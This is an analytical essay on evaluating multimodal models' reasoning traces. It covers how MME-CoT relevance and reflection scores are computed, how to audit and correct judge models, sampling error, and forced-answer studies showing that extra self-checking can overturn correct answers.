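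The score reflects superfluous descriptions of the image, but the judge's prompt prevents it from reflecting repeated reasoning. This is easy to miss from the formula alone. *Mind with Eyes* (2025), a survey of multimodal reasoning, presents the same formula under the name "Efficiency" and describes it as directly reflecting redundant information in the model's output.

### Converting the published rates

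The published rates are out of 100. The percentage of steps that are relevant equals the published rate multiplied by 0.2, plus 80. QVQ's 83.7 then becomes 96.7%, and the 92.9 of Qwen2-VL-72B, the model it was built on, becomes 98.6%. The 9.2-point gap between their published rates is therefore a difference of 1.8 percentage points in the share of relevant steps. In a trace of forty steps, QVQ would have 1.3 irrelevant steps on average and Qwen2-VL-72B about 0.6.

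All fourteen models in the table are similarly close together. The lowest rate is Mulberry's 79.0 and the highest is InternVL2.5-8B's 96.8, which correspond to 95.8% and 99.4% of steps. (The conversion assumes that negative scores stay negative when they enter the average. If the scoring script set them to zero, the true shares would be somewhat lower.)

MVPBench can be used to check that the published rates are rescaled. Dong and colleagues define their step relevance score as the plain proportion of all steps that are relevant. Five models appear on both benchmarks.

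| Model | MME-CoT relevance rate | Converted to a share of steps | MVPBench step relevance score (single image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 98.4% | 98.42% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 88.1 | 97.6% | 97.63% |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 90.6 | 98.1% | 97.88% |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 90.8 | 98.2% | 96.91% |
| QVQ-72B | 83.7 | 96.7% | 85.29% |

For the first four models, the converted shares are within 1.3 points of MVPBench's scores, while the unconverted rates are six to ten points below them. The two benchmarks use different questions, so it is partly luck that the figures for GPT-4o and LLaVA-CoT match to the first decimal. But the overall pattern would be hard to explain if MME-CoT's figures were plain percentages.

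QVQ is the exception. The judge rejected about one in thirty of its steps on MME-CoT and one in seven on MVPBench, even though its scores on the two benchmarks, 83.7 and 85.29, are close. On MME-CoT's scale, a share of 85.29% would be a relevance rate of only 26.5.

Several differences between the benchmarks could explain this gap. MVPBench asks about physical scenes, which give a verbose model plenty to describe. It counts a step as relevant if its main content "directly contributes to problem-solving", so a strict judge could exclude a repeated step. The limit of 512 new tokens may also matter if QVQ uses many of them to describe the scene before it starts to reason. A mix-up of scales would also explain the gap, because a rescaled score of 85.29 corresponds to 97.1% of steps, close to the result on MME-CoT, but this is only a guess, as Dong and colleagues give no sign of rescaling. The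 two scores measure different things on different questions, and only a rerun with one prompt and one formula would make them comparable.

QVQ's efficiency average of 67.9 is lower than the mean of its two components, relevance rate and reflection quality. The project's leaderboard, *Benchmarking Chain-of-Thought in Large Multimodal Models for Reasoning Quality, Robustness, and Efficiency*, repeats this value. Virgo's average is also slightly off, at 75.3 instead of 75.6, while the other twelve are correct up to rounding. Perhaps one of QVQ's components changed and the average didn't. An average of 67.9 would require either a relevance rate of 74.1 or a reflection quality of 52.1. That relevance rate would roughly double QVQ's gap to Qwen2-VL-72B, to 3.8 percentage points of steps. The lay summary of the version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, mentions 16 models instead of 14, so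 the tables there may differ.

### Where models lose focus

MME-CoT also gives separate relevance rates for image descriptions and for conclusions. The shares in brackets are the converted values.

| Model | Image descriptions | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| QVQ-72B | 63.9 (92.8%) | 95.1 (99.0%) |
| Virgo-72B | 79.8 (96.0%) | 95.6 (99.1%) |
| Kimi k1.5 | 82.2 (96.4%) | 97.2 (99.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 82.4 (96.5%) | 99.1 (99.8%) |
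| Qwen2-VL-72B | 86.0 (97.2%) | 98.7 (99.7%) |

Nearly all the irrelevant material is in the image descriptions. Jiang and colleagues report that models tend to write exhaustive captions, whether or not the details matter for the question.

The conclusions column is the clearest evidence that the metric misses redundant checks. When a self-check restates or revises a result, the judge will usually list it as an inference, as it did with QVQ's double-check of the puppies. The judge marked only about one in a hundred of QVQ's conclusions as irrelevant, but with the prompt for reflection quality, the same judge model rejected nearly four in ten of QVQ's self-checks.

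Performance also varies by domain. QVQ scores 92.7 in mathematics, 94.9 in logic and 95.9 in science, but only 86.9 on general scenes, 57.7 on space-time questions and 52.6 on OCR. Even the OCR score corresponds to 90.5% relevant steps. A likely reason is that a geometry diagram contains little besides the problem, while a street scene or a full page of text contains a lot that is irrelevant to the question.

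(The benchmark's table labels these domain scores "efficiency", but they can't include reflection quality. Virgo's lowest domain score is 82.1. Even with perfect relevance, an average of 82.1 would require a reflection quality of 64.2, and Virgo's overall reflection quality is just 60.6. The domain scores must therefore be relevance rates or something very close to them.)

Jiang and colleagues suggest that models with long traces may be more prone to distraction, but the evidence is thin. Of the three models that write self-checks, only QVQ has an unusually low relevance rate. Kimi k1.5's rate is 92.2, marginally above GPT-4o's 92.0, and Virgo's 90.6 is in the middle of the field. GPT-4o writes much shorter answers, yet its rate falls to 64.7 on space-time questions, and LLaVA-OV-7B's falls to 24.8 on the same questions.

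The relevance rate is still useful for detecting unnecessary description in visual self-checks. If a model says it will check the figure again and then describes the whole scene, the judge can mark the superfluous details as irrelevant. But if the model looks at the right part of the figure and reports the same value as before, the step counts as relevant, even if the model has already checked it four times.

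### Measuring repetition directly

A direct measure of redundancy has to connect each self-check with the claim it re-examines. It then has to establish whether the check adds evidence or uses another method, and count the tokens in the checks that do neither. The result could be a simple share:

$$\text{Redundant share} = \frac{\text{tokens in redundant self-checks}}{\text{all tokens in the trace}}$$

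QVQ's answer to the puppy question is short enough to try this by hand, counting words instead of tokens. After about 180 of the trace's roughly 370 words, QVQ has established that neither puppy has its tongue out. A passage that begins "Wait a minute" then restates both counts in just over 50 words, and the double-check restates them again in just under 50. Over a quarter of the text therefore repeats a result that QVQ had already reached, and the relevance rate doesn't penalise any of it. This estimate assumes that QVQ wasn't gathering new evidence from the photographs when it wrote those sentences.

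*CoTJudger* (2026), a framework for evaluating the traces of reasoning models, includes a judge prompt for the matching step. The judge receives the question and a numbered list of steps, and identifies pairs in which a later step repeats or only slightly modifies an earlier one. It considers both meaning and wording, and explains each pairing. A step that produces a new intermediate result is probably not redundant. This rule is sensible for self-checks because it avoids marking most of a second derivation by another method as redundant. The last line of such a derivation is a borderline case because it repeats a result from earlier in the trace.

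The prompt allows each step to repeat at most one earlier step. QVQ's double-check repeats two observations, one for each photograph, so it would have to be split before the judge could match it properly. MME-CoT's division into steps would be a poor starting point because it discourages duplicate content. A redundancy judge needs steps that keep every repetition and its position in the text, so that a program can count the tokens.

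*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) measures repetition by representing a trace as a graph of steps, merging repeated steps, and recording how much shorter the trace becomes. It then estimates how much shorter a minimal route through the remaining steps would be. Across models, repetition accounts for 6.6% of steps on average, while unnecessary or badly ordered steps account for 49.0%. If these proportions carried over to multimodal models, removing every repeated check would shorten traces far less than better planning would.

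However, the 6.6% isn't an estimate of useless checking. The analysis classifies these loops as verification and exploration and treats them as good redundancy, whereas MME-CoT's judge would reject many of them as repetition. Collapsing the loops can't show whether returning to an earlier step was useful. The loops also start to appear only when traces reach 35 to 45 steps, and MME-CoT's judge has to stop listing steps at 40. The studies divide traces differently, so these numbers aren't exactly comparable, but the limit could hide much of the repetition in very long traces.

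Other studies measure redundancy by position, which avoids the need for matching. *APR* (2026) finds the point where a trace first reaches its answer and treats the text after that point as redundant, because that text is mostly repeated verification that rarely changes the answer. In tests on four reasoning models and six mathematical benchmarks, this redundancy appeared in both correct and wrong answers. In some cases, the model reached an answer but used up its 8,192-token limit on further checking before it could submit the answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measures how much of the end of a trace can be removed while the model still gives the correct answer. It covers only correct answers, so it excludes cases where a model repeatedly endorses the same wrong answer.

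A self-check's position is an imperfect substitute for its content. Neither measure counts a check as redundant if it comes before the answer, even when it only repeats an earlier observation. Both can also count a confirmation by an independent method as redundant if it comes after the answer.

The measures that take the least compute use only the wording. *R-KV* (2025) compared three reasoning models with reference solutions to mathematical problems, and found that the models wrote 8 to 14 times as many tokens and repeated single words and pairs of words 5 to 7 times as often. Much of the extra repetition may come from the extra length, because any long text about a triangle will use the word "triangle" many times. *ENTRA* (2026) uses textual entropy, a measure of how varied the text is, because repetitive text is easier to predict. It identifies unnecessary verification as a dominant form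 of redundancy in text models. These measures are better at flagging possibly redundant traces than at judging a single check, because two different proofs about the same triangle share most of their vocabulary, and a paraphrase can repeat a claim in entirely new words.

All of these measures were developed for text reasoning. The closest work on multimodal traces is *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), which counts visual and verbal self-checks at different points in the trace and finds that verbal ones peak about halfway through while visual ones decline. These counts show when models make each kind of check, but not whether a check adds a new observation or repeats an earlier one.

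MME-CoT already collects some of the missing information. Its code saves reflection-quality files, and counting the "repetition" labels in them would give the share of self-checks that are repeats. To measure the share of tokens in repeated checks, the judge would also have to quote each one and identify the claim it repeats.

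## Checking the judge and the sample before trusting a score

QVQ's reflection quality score of 61.7% is based on GPT-4o's labels for QVQ's self-checks on one set of questions. GPT-4o mislabels some self-checks, and a different set of questions would have produced a different score. Researchers can estimate the size of both errors, but the MME-CoT preprint estimates neither.

### How a judge miscounts

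A judge model has to find the self-checks in a trace, decide where each one begins and ends, and label it. Mistakes in the first two steps change the score's denominator, which accurate labeling can't correct. Suppose a set of traces contains 100 self-checks, 60 of them valid. The judge finds 38 of the 40 invalid ones but only 45 of the valid ones, because some are easy to miss. Even if it labels all 83 correctly, the score is 45/83, or 54%, instead of 60%.

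How the judge divides a trace into self-checks can matter just as much. If a model tries three wrong values in a row while re-examining a bar in a chart, the judge can count one failed self-check or three. If the rest of the trace has three valid checks, the score is 75% with one failure counted and 50% with three.

The wording of the judge's prompt also determines which steps are listed as self-checks. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the self-checks in mathematical traces from four text models. Their prompt counts a step as reflection only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning, and it excludes steps that mainly calculate. A line like "9/45 = 1/5, as required" would probably be excluded, though it verifies a result. MME-CoT's prompt is looser, since a new thought can be enough to count as reflection. Two judges that followed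 their respective prompts perfectly would therefore still produce different lists from the same trace.

Long and colleagues remove one source of variation by having a program split the trace into steps at line breaks, so the judge can't merge or divide them. But a long paragraph may contain two self-checks and get only one label.

### What the judge can see

Jiang and colleagues give GPT-4o, their judge, the annotators' key steps because many of the questions are too hard for it to solve alone. When they tested GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, it answered only 40.6% of the reasoning questions correctly. If it had the image but not the key steps, it would often be grading solutions to problems that it gets wrong itself.

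But the key steps are a poor substitute for the picture. In one of the benchmark's examples, a model compares two foods and describes the second as a plate of roasted potatoes, while the annotator wrote that it looks like chicken. GPT-4o gave the response a precision of 5/5, so it accepted the potatoes. In scoring recall, it found only three of the four key steps, and the missing one is presumably the chicken. Someone would have to look at the photograph to tell whether the model or the annotator misidentified the food. If the model's self-check were about that plate, the judge would face the same two conflicting descriptions.

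The printed prompts leave out the image, but programs often attach images separately from the text. Anyone who reruns the benchmark should therefore check the call that sends the prompt to GPT-4o, as well as what goes into the annotation slot. The dataset page, *MME CoT VLMEvalKit*, lists key steps and reference captions as separate fields. The key steps are up to about 2,300 characters long and the captions up to about 6,000, so a judge that receives both can have much more evidence about the picture than one that receives only the key steps.

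There is also some doubt about which version of the judge produced the scores, because the preprint calls it "GPT-4o", a name that covers several dated versions OpenAI released in 2024. Jiang and colleagues invite developers to email in their models' responses for new leaderboard entries, so scores from different months could come from different versions. A simple safeguard is to have the judge rescore a fixed set of old traces whenever its version changes.

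Even a printed prompt may not be the exact text the judge received. The prompt for reflection quality opens with "Here's a refined prompt that improves clarity and structure", which looks like a chatbot's reply pasted in with the prompt. The line is probably harmless, but it is unclear whether GPT-4o received it.

### How often a judge agrees with a person

Jiang and colleagues put considerable human work into the annotations, but they don't compare GPT-4o's labels with human ones in the preprint. Their error analysis covers 200 of QVQ's responses. If they kept a label for each self-check, they could compare those labels with GPT-4o's on the same responses.

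Long and colleagues made such a comparison for text. They drew 1,000 reflection steps at random, and a human expert labelled each one independently of GPT-5. The main labels were corrective recheck, confirmatory recheck and rethink (a change of strategy). The rows in the table are the expert's labels and the columns are GPT-5's.

| Expert's label | Corrective | Confirmatory | Rethink | Unable to classify | Total |
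|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 47 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 54 |
| Confirmatory | 1 | 369 | 17 | 41 | 428 |
| Rethink | 0 | 4 | 471 | 43 | 518 |

The two agreed on 887 steps, or 88.7%. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa allows for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.887 - 0.416}{1 - 0.416} \approx 0.81$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

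In the table, GPT-5 agreed with the expert on 97.4% of the steps it classified, which is more encouraging than the headline figure. It left 89 steps unclassified, and these account for most of the 113 disagreements. Long and colleagues attribute most disagreements to neighbouring categories, such as corrective and confirmatory rechecks, but their matrix has only two cases of that kind. Confusion between a confirmatory recheck and a rethink is far more common.

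The refusals also had little effect on the most important result, the share of rechecks that were corrective. The expert labeled 54 of 482 rechecks as corrective (11.2%), and GPT-5 labeled 48 of 422 (11.4%). This is because GPT-5 declined similar proportions of the corrective and confirmatory rechecks, about 9% and 10%.

Overall agreement with the expert is a poor measure of whether a judge can recognise corrective rechecks, because they are rare. A judge that labelled every recheck "confirmatory" would still agree with the expert 89% of the time, so accuracy on corrective rechecks has to be reported separately. GPT-5 recognised 47 of the 54 corrective rechecks, or 87%. With so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 76% to 94%.

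GPT-5 had already identified all 1,000 steps in the study as reflection, so the comparison can't measure how many self-checks GPT-5 missed. The study also used only one expert, so it can't measure how often two people would have agreed.

I would expect GPT-4o to do worse on MME-CoT, and not only because it is an older model.

The judge can verify a recheck in a mathematical text from the text alone, but when an image is involved, the fact needed to verify it may be missing from both the trace and the annotations. The 88.7% figure therefore can't replace an audit on multimodal traces.

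### Auditing the judge

An audit starts with a random sample of questions and the whole trace for each. The sample has to include traces in which the judge found no self-checks, or the audit will repeat the gap in the GPT-5 comparison. Two annotators then work separately. They see the image and the key steps, but not the judge's output or the model's name. They mark every self-check in the trace before they label any.

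For each self-check, the annotators record whether the conclusion was right before the check, whether it was right afterward, and whether the check added new evidence or a new method. These answers distinguish checks that fail to fix a wrong conclusion from checks that replace a right conclusion with a wrong one. MME-CoT's "wrong conclusion" label covers both. The annotators also note whether the check concerns the image or the reasoning. *MiCEval* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides multimodal traces into image descriptions and reasoning steps for evaluation.

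The first step is to measure how well the two annotators agree on each error type. If they can't agree on what counts as repetition, the judge's repetition score has no clear meaning, and the definition needs revising. Once the annotators have resolved their disagreements, the judge's output should be compared with their labels. The comparison should give the share of self-checks that the judge missed, the share of items it listed that weren't self-checks, and the share of valid and invalid checks that it labelled correctly.

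A second judge model, preferably from another developer, costs little to add. GPT-4o drafted the material behind MME-CoT's key steps, was itself tested on the benchmark and graded the responses, so it may favour solutions worded like its own. A person should review the cases where the two judges disagree and some of those where they agree, because two judges without the image can make the same mistake. Running one judge with and without the image on the same visual self-checks would measure how much the missing image affects its verdicts.

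### Correcting for the judge's errors

With the audit's results, a researcher can correct the published share. Let $s$ be the share of valid self-checks that the judge recognises as valid, and $f$ the share of invalid ones that it recognises as invalid. If the true share of valid checks is $\pi$, the judge will report

$$p = s\,\pi + (1-f)(1-\pi)$$

The first term is the valid checks that the judge accepts, and the second is the invalid ones that it lets through. Solving for the true share gives

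$$\pi = \frac{p + f - 1}{s + f - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. If the judge recognises 90% of valid checks and 80% of invalid ones, QVQ's measured 61.7% corresponds to a true share of 0.417/0.7, or about 59.6%. If the judge instead recognises 80% of valid checks and 90% of invalid ones, the true share is 0.517/0.7, or about 73.9%.

Both judges are right 85% of the time on an even mix of valid and invalid checks, yet the corrected shares differ by 14 percentage points. The lenient judge's false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancel out, while the strict judge makes far more false rejections than false acceptances. Readers can't see this difference if an audit reports only overall agreement.

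A small audit leaves the corrected figure uncertain. If annotators labelled 120 checks valid and 80 invalid, and the judge classified 90% and 80% of them correctly, respectively, the uncertainty in those two rates alone would put a margin of about 7 points either way on the corrected 59.6%. Estimating an 80% recognition rate to within 5 points takes about 250 invalid checks. The formula also does not account for self-checks that the judge failed to find.

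If the judge makes both kinds of error at the same rates for every model, it shrinks the differences between their scores. With $s + f - 1 = 0.7$, the 10.5-point gap between Kimi k1.5 and QVQ would correspond to a true gap of 15 points. But a judge may be more lenient with one model, perhaps because its prose is more confident. For example, two models might each have a true share of 65% valid checks, and the judge might recognise 90% of the valid checks from both. If it catches 80% of the invalid checks from one model but only 60% from the other, it will report shares of 65.5% and 72.5%. The audit therefore needs to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model.

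### Sampling error

Even a perfect judge would give a different score on a different set of questions. Imagine a sample of 300 self-checks, of which 72.2% are valid. If the checks are independent, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.722 \times 0.278}{300}} \approx 0.051$$

or about 5 points either way. But self-checks from the same trace aren't independent. A model that has misread a diagram may repeat the misreading in every check, and all of them will fail together.

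If each question contributes $m$ self-checks, this clustering multiplies the variance by

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the outcomes within a question are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 300 checks come from 50 questions with six each, and $\rho$ is 0.4. Then $D$ is 3, and the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$ to about 9 points. The 300 checks carry only as much information as 100 independent ones.

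A researcher can calculate an interval without estimating $\rho$ by drawing questions at random from the sample, with replacement, keeping all the self-checks of each question together, and recalculating the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores give an interval that allows for the clustering. Correcting for judge error widens the interval further, because dividing by 0.7 turns a margin of 9 points into nearly 13.

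### Kimi k1.5's 150 questions

The sample for Kimi k1.5 has 115 reasoning and 35 perception questions. On the perception questions, Kimi scored 65.7% with step-by-step reasoning and 62.9% without, which is 23 correct answers against 22. The published stability score of +2.9 is therefore a net difference of one question, and a sample of 35 can establish little. Jiang and colleagues mark the score as unreliable for another reason, which is that Kimi kept writing out its reasoning when told to answer directly. Their leaderboard, *Benchmarking Chain-of-Thought in Large Multimodal Models for Reasoning Quality, Robustness, and Efficiency*, lists the score without the mark.

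Kimi also ranks first for reasoning quality, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 64.2, compared with 64.0 for GPT-4o. A lead of 0.2 points on so few questions is no evidence that Kimi is better, especially since GPT-4o's score comes from the full benchmark.

Kimi's reflection quality of 72.2% is somewhat more reliable. Key steps exist only for the reasoning questions, so the judge had a reference for at most 115 of Kimi's traces. The preprint doesn't give the number of self-checks, but if the score is an average by question, we can still limit the margin of error. Each question's share lies between 0 and 100%, so with an average of 72.2% the standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{0.722 \times 0.278}$, or about 45 points. With 115 questions, the margin of error is at most about 8 points. If only 80 of the traces contained self-checks, it could be nearly 10.

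The same calculation for QVQ, with up to 837 reasoning questions, gives a margin of at most about 3 points. Kimi's lead of 10.5 points then has a margin of roughly 9, so it could be anywhere from 2 to 19 points. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the lead, but a small difference in the judge's leniency could account for much of it. A better comparison would use only QVQ's results on the questions Kimi answered. That would remove any difference in difficulty between the two sets and wouldn't require new responses from either model.

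### What to report

Most of the information a reader needs to judge a reflection score fits in a line or two, and the MME-CoT preprint includes some of it.

| What to state | In the MME-CoT preprint |
|---|---|
| Judge model and dated version | "GPT-4o", without a date |
| Full prompt, and whether the judge gets the image | Prompt in full, with no slot for an image |
| Caps on the judge's list, and how many traces reach them | Cap of 30 self-checks, no count of traces |
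| Averaging rule | A formula that fits pooling or an average by question |
| Number of self-checks and questions | Questions only |
| Agreement with people, by error type | None |
| Interval that allows for clustering | None |
| Traces without self-checks | A score of 100 for models considered incapable of reflection |

The last item would be easy to improve. The judge prompt already allows GPT-4o to return an empty list, so GPT-4o could identify the traces that contain no self-checks. Under the instructions in Jiang and colleagues' code repository, users can instead skip the judge for a model without a reflection process, and the scoring script fills in the missing results.

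A usable entry for the invented sample of 300 self-checks, spread over 50 questions, might read: "Of 300 self-checks pooled from 50 of 60 traces, 72% were valid (95% interval 63–81%). The other ten traces had none, and no trace reached the cap of 30. The judge was GPT-4o (November 2024 version), which was not given the image. The score is not corrected for judge error."

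## Testing whether further checking changes the answer

An audited judge can separate sound self-checks from unsound ones, but its judgments don't show whether those checks affected the model's answer. To test this, a researcher has to stop the model before the check and make it answer.

### Forcing an answer partway through a trace

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), a study of text-only models, describes the procedure, which builds on 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues. The model first writes a complete trace with steps $R_1, \dots, R_n$. A program then keeps only the first $i$ steps and adds the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer. The model has to complete that answer, $A_i$. Repeating this after every step gives a series $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer without any reasoning.

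With an answer key, each forced answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A trace with the series 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 reached the correct answer on the third forced answer and kept it. A trace with the series 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 reached it on the second and lost it on the fourth.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), also on text-only models, cuts each trace at fixed fractions of its length instead. This takes less computation when traces run to hundreds of steps, but it can't identify which step changed the answer. Testing a particular self-check requires cutting the trace immediately before and after it.

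### Harmful overthinking in multimodal models

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, applied the procedure to four multimodal models trained to reason before they answer: MM-Eureka, R1-VL, ThinkLite-VL and VL-Rethinker. They also tested DualMind-VLM, which is trained to decide whether a question needs reasoning. The questions came from six benchmarks: AI2D (diagrams), MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse (mathematics with figures), and MMStar and VMCBench (general questions about images).

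Their program splits a trace into steps at line breaks, then cuts it before the first step and after every step. At each cut it appends the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by a "Final Answer" heading and an open box for the result. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, extracts the result for comparison with the answer key.

Caldarella and colleagues define overthinking as any reasoning after the first correct forced answer. They call it verbose if the final answer is still correct and harmful if it is wrong. The harmful rate $H$ is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly at some cut but incorrectly at the end. They also calculate the accuracy a model would have if it always stopped at its first correct prefix, the shortest opening part of the trace that produces the correct answer. The table gives the results on MMStar, in percent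 of questions.

| Model | No reasoning | Full trace | Best prefix | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | 60.3 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 7.6 |
| R1-VL | 54.5 | 58.5 | 70.8 | 12.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 64.1 | 65.6 | 76.7 | 11.1 |
| VL-Rethinker | 62.7 | 63.0 | 76.7 | 13.7 |
| DualMind-VLM | 62.3 | 64.4 | 71.5 | 7.1 |

If a model was right at some cut, its final answer is either still right or has become wrong. It follows that

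$$\text{best-prefix accuracy} = \text{final accuracy} + H$$

For VL-Rethinker, 63.0 and 13.7 add up to 76.7. The paper's two main findings, that models lose correct answers and that perfect stopping would raise accuracy, therefore express the same measurement.

Across the five models, the harmful rate was 3.9% to 7.8% on AI2D, 4.4% to 9.6% on VMCBench and 6.6% to 14.2% on MathVista. The largest gap between the best prefix and the full trace was 23.3 points, for R1-VL on MathVision (the maximum given in the abstract is 21). The average gap was about 10 points, more than the models had gained from their reasoning training.

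Accuracy can stay almost the same while many answers change, as VL-Rethinker's results on MMStar show. It scored 62.7% without reasoning and 63.0% with its full trace. If the first figure is the score at the empty prefix, another 14.0% of questions were wrong there but right at some later cut, and 13.7% were right at some cut but wrong at the end. The 0.3-point gain is the difference between these two percentages.

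Caldarella and colleagues also examined the errors in 4,842 harmful traces. A judge model, Qwen3.6-35B, compared the last correct prefix with the full trace and labeled the new error as visual, logical or calculation. Calculation errors were not the largest group for any model on any benchmark. On MathVerse, logical errors made up more than half of the cases for four of the five models. Visual errors made up 64.5% of ThinkLite-VL's cases on AI2D and 73.8% on MathVision. These labels come from a single judge model and need the same kind of audit as GPT-4o's.

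In one of the visual cases, a model correctly counted six missing bricks in a wall, then wrongly added that two were missing on the right side and changed its answer to five. In a logical case, it correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, even though it had explained that herring would increase. Further checking can therefore lead a model to misread the image or give an answer that contradicts its own reasoning.

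### Why the best prefix is an upper bound

Finding the first correct prefix requires comparing each forced answer with the answer key, which a deployed model doesn't have. Caldarella and colleagues therefore present the score as a measure of what models lose by continuing to reason, not as a method a deployed model could use.

The score is also generous, because it takes only one correct forced answer anywhere in the trace. Imagine a model that understands nothing and picks one of four options at random at each of five cuts. Its final answer is right 25% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the five guesses is right is

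$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$$

so its harmful rate would be 51%, even though it never had an answer to lose. More cuts mean more chances of a lucky hit, and this favours models with long traces. DualMind-VLM, which writes the shortest traces, has the lowest harmful rate on all four benchmarks with ranges or results given above.

Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation by comparing answer formats. If lucky hits were the main cause, the harmful rate should be higher on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones, where a guess is unlikely to be right. But among questions that a model solved at some cut, it later got 11% of the multiple-choice ones and 24% of the free-form ones wrong. This is reasonable evidence, though free-form questions may also be harder and have longer traces. A cleaner comparison would give the models the same questions with and without the answer options.

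Their results for text-only models are harder to attribute to luck. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, Qwen3 scored 58.3% with its full trace and 91.7% at its best prefix. Random guessing can't account for this 33-point gap, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. However, some of these traces may have hit a length limit before the model submitted its answer, which would be a different problem from abandoning a correct answer.

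A stricter version of the measure would count a model as right only if its forced answer stayed correct over several consecutive cuts. This would exclude many lucky guesses without requiring new traces.

Much of the gap may be impossible to close without the answer key. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% with five steps and to 63.2% with two, so the rule must have prevented more corrections than new errors.

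They also report that the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, because a shortened trace can't contain a correct prefix that the full trace lacks. Yet adding accuracy and harmful rate gives a best-prefix accuracy of 82.7% for the shortened traces, compared with 76.6% for the full ones. Either they used new traces for this test or they calculated the rate differently.

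Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, had more success with a small detector that reads a model's internal state and predicts when its answer is ready. Stopping at that point raised average accuracy by 3.13 points on MMStar and 3.30 points on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday scenes. These gains are much smaller than most of the gaps in the table, but they can't be treated as a fraction of those gaps because the models tested were different.

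### Repairs, breaks and the net gain

Harmful overthinking covers everything after the first correct forced answer, and much of that isn't self-checking. If a model guesses correctly before writing any reasoning, all of its reasoning counts as overthinking, including its first attempt to solve the problem. The first candidate answer, where the model itself first states an answer in the trace, is a better starting point for measuring self-checks because what follows is mostly checking.

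Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and its first candidate answer is right on 600 of them. Later checking corrects 40 wrong answers and makes 25 right ones wrong.

| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate right | 575 | 25 | 600 |
| First candidate wrong | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 615 | 385 | 1,000 |

The repair rate, the share of wrong first candidates that end up right, is 40/400, or 10%. The break rate, the share of right first candidates that end up wrong, is 25/600, or 4.2%. The net gain is 15 questions in 1,000, or 1.5 percentage points. Perfect stopping would keep the 40 repairs and avoid the 25 breaks, for an accuracy of 64.0%, but it would require knowing in advance which 25 right answers further checking would change to wrong ones.

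Like reflection quality, the net gain depends on how often the model is right before it checks. If the share of right first candidates is $a$, the repair rate $r$ and the break rate $b$, then

$$\text{Net gain} = (1-a)\,r - a\,b$$

If the same model answered easier questions, so that 90% of its first candidates were right, with both rates unchanged, the net gain would be 0.1 × 10% − 0.9 × 4.2%, a loss of about 2.8 points. At these rates, checking helps only when fewer than about 71% of first candidates are right. A study that reports only the net gain on one benchmark therefore can't show whether checking would help on another.

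A net gain of 1.5 points on 1,000 questions is also barely distinguishable from zero. Only the 65 questions whose result changed contribute to it, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 3.1 points.

### Counts from text-only models

The most direct evidence on first candidate answers comes from text-only models. *First Try Matters* used a language model to mark every line that stated a candidate answer in 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models. Human annotators accepted about 94% of a sample of 426 marked candidates.

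Corrective self-checks mostly made up less than 2% of all self-checks, but average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model, between the first candidate answer and the final one. Accuracy fell in only three of the 40 combinations of model and dataset.

These results are consistent because the 2% is a share of all self-checks, most of which re-examine something already right. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five datasets, the first candidate from Qwen3-8B was right 92.2% of the time, and the model stated nearly seven candidates per trace. On the two AIME contests, where it had more errors to find, it stated about four.

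The gain in accuracy gives a lower bound on the share of errors that checking repaired. Averaged over the datasets, 81.2% of Qwen3-8B's first candidates and 84.7% of its final answers were right. Checking must therefore have repaired at least 3.5 of the 18.8 percentage points that were wrong at first, or about 19%. Across the eight models, this lower bound ranges from about 7% to 19%. The actual repair rate is higher wherever checking also made some right answers wrong.

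Some of these repairs may be artefacts. If the program misreads a correct first candidate, or the model first writes it in a form that the answer checker rejects, the later version will look like a correction. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, saw this in DeepSeek-R1, another text-only model. Checking after its first answer corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting. In QwQ, further checking repaired nothing and made three correct answers wrong.

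Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct itself and cut each trace after the first wrong answer. They used instructions and examples to prompt the model to reflect more fully on what had gone wrong and what else to try. This fixed 43 of the 62 answers, so the models can evidently correct themselves better than their usual double-checks suggest. But all 62 answers were known to be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often, if at all, the same prompt would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

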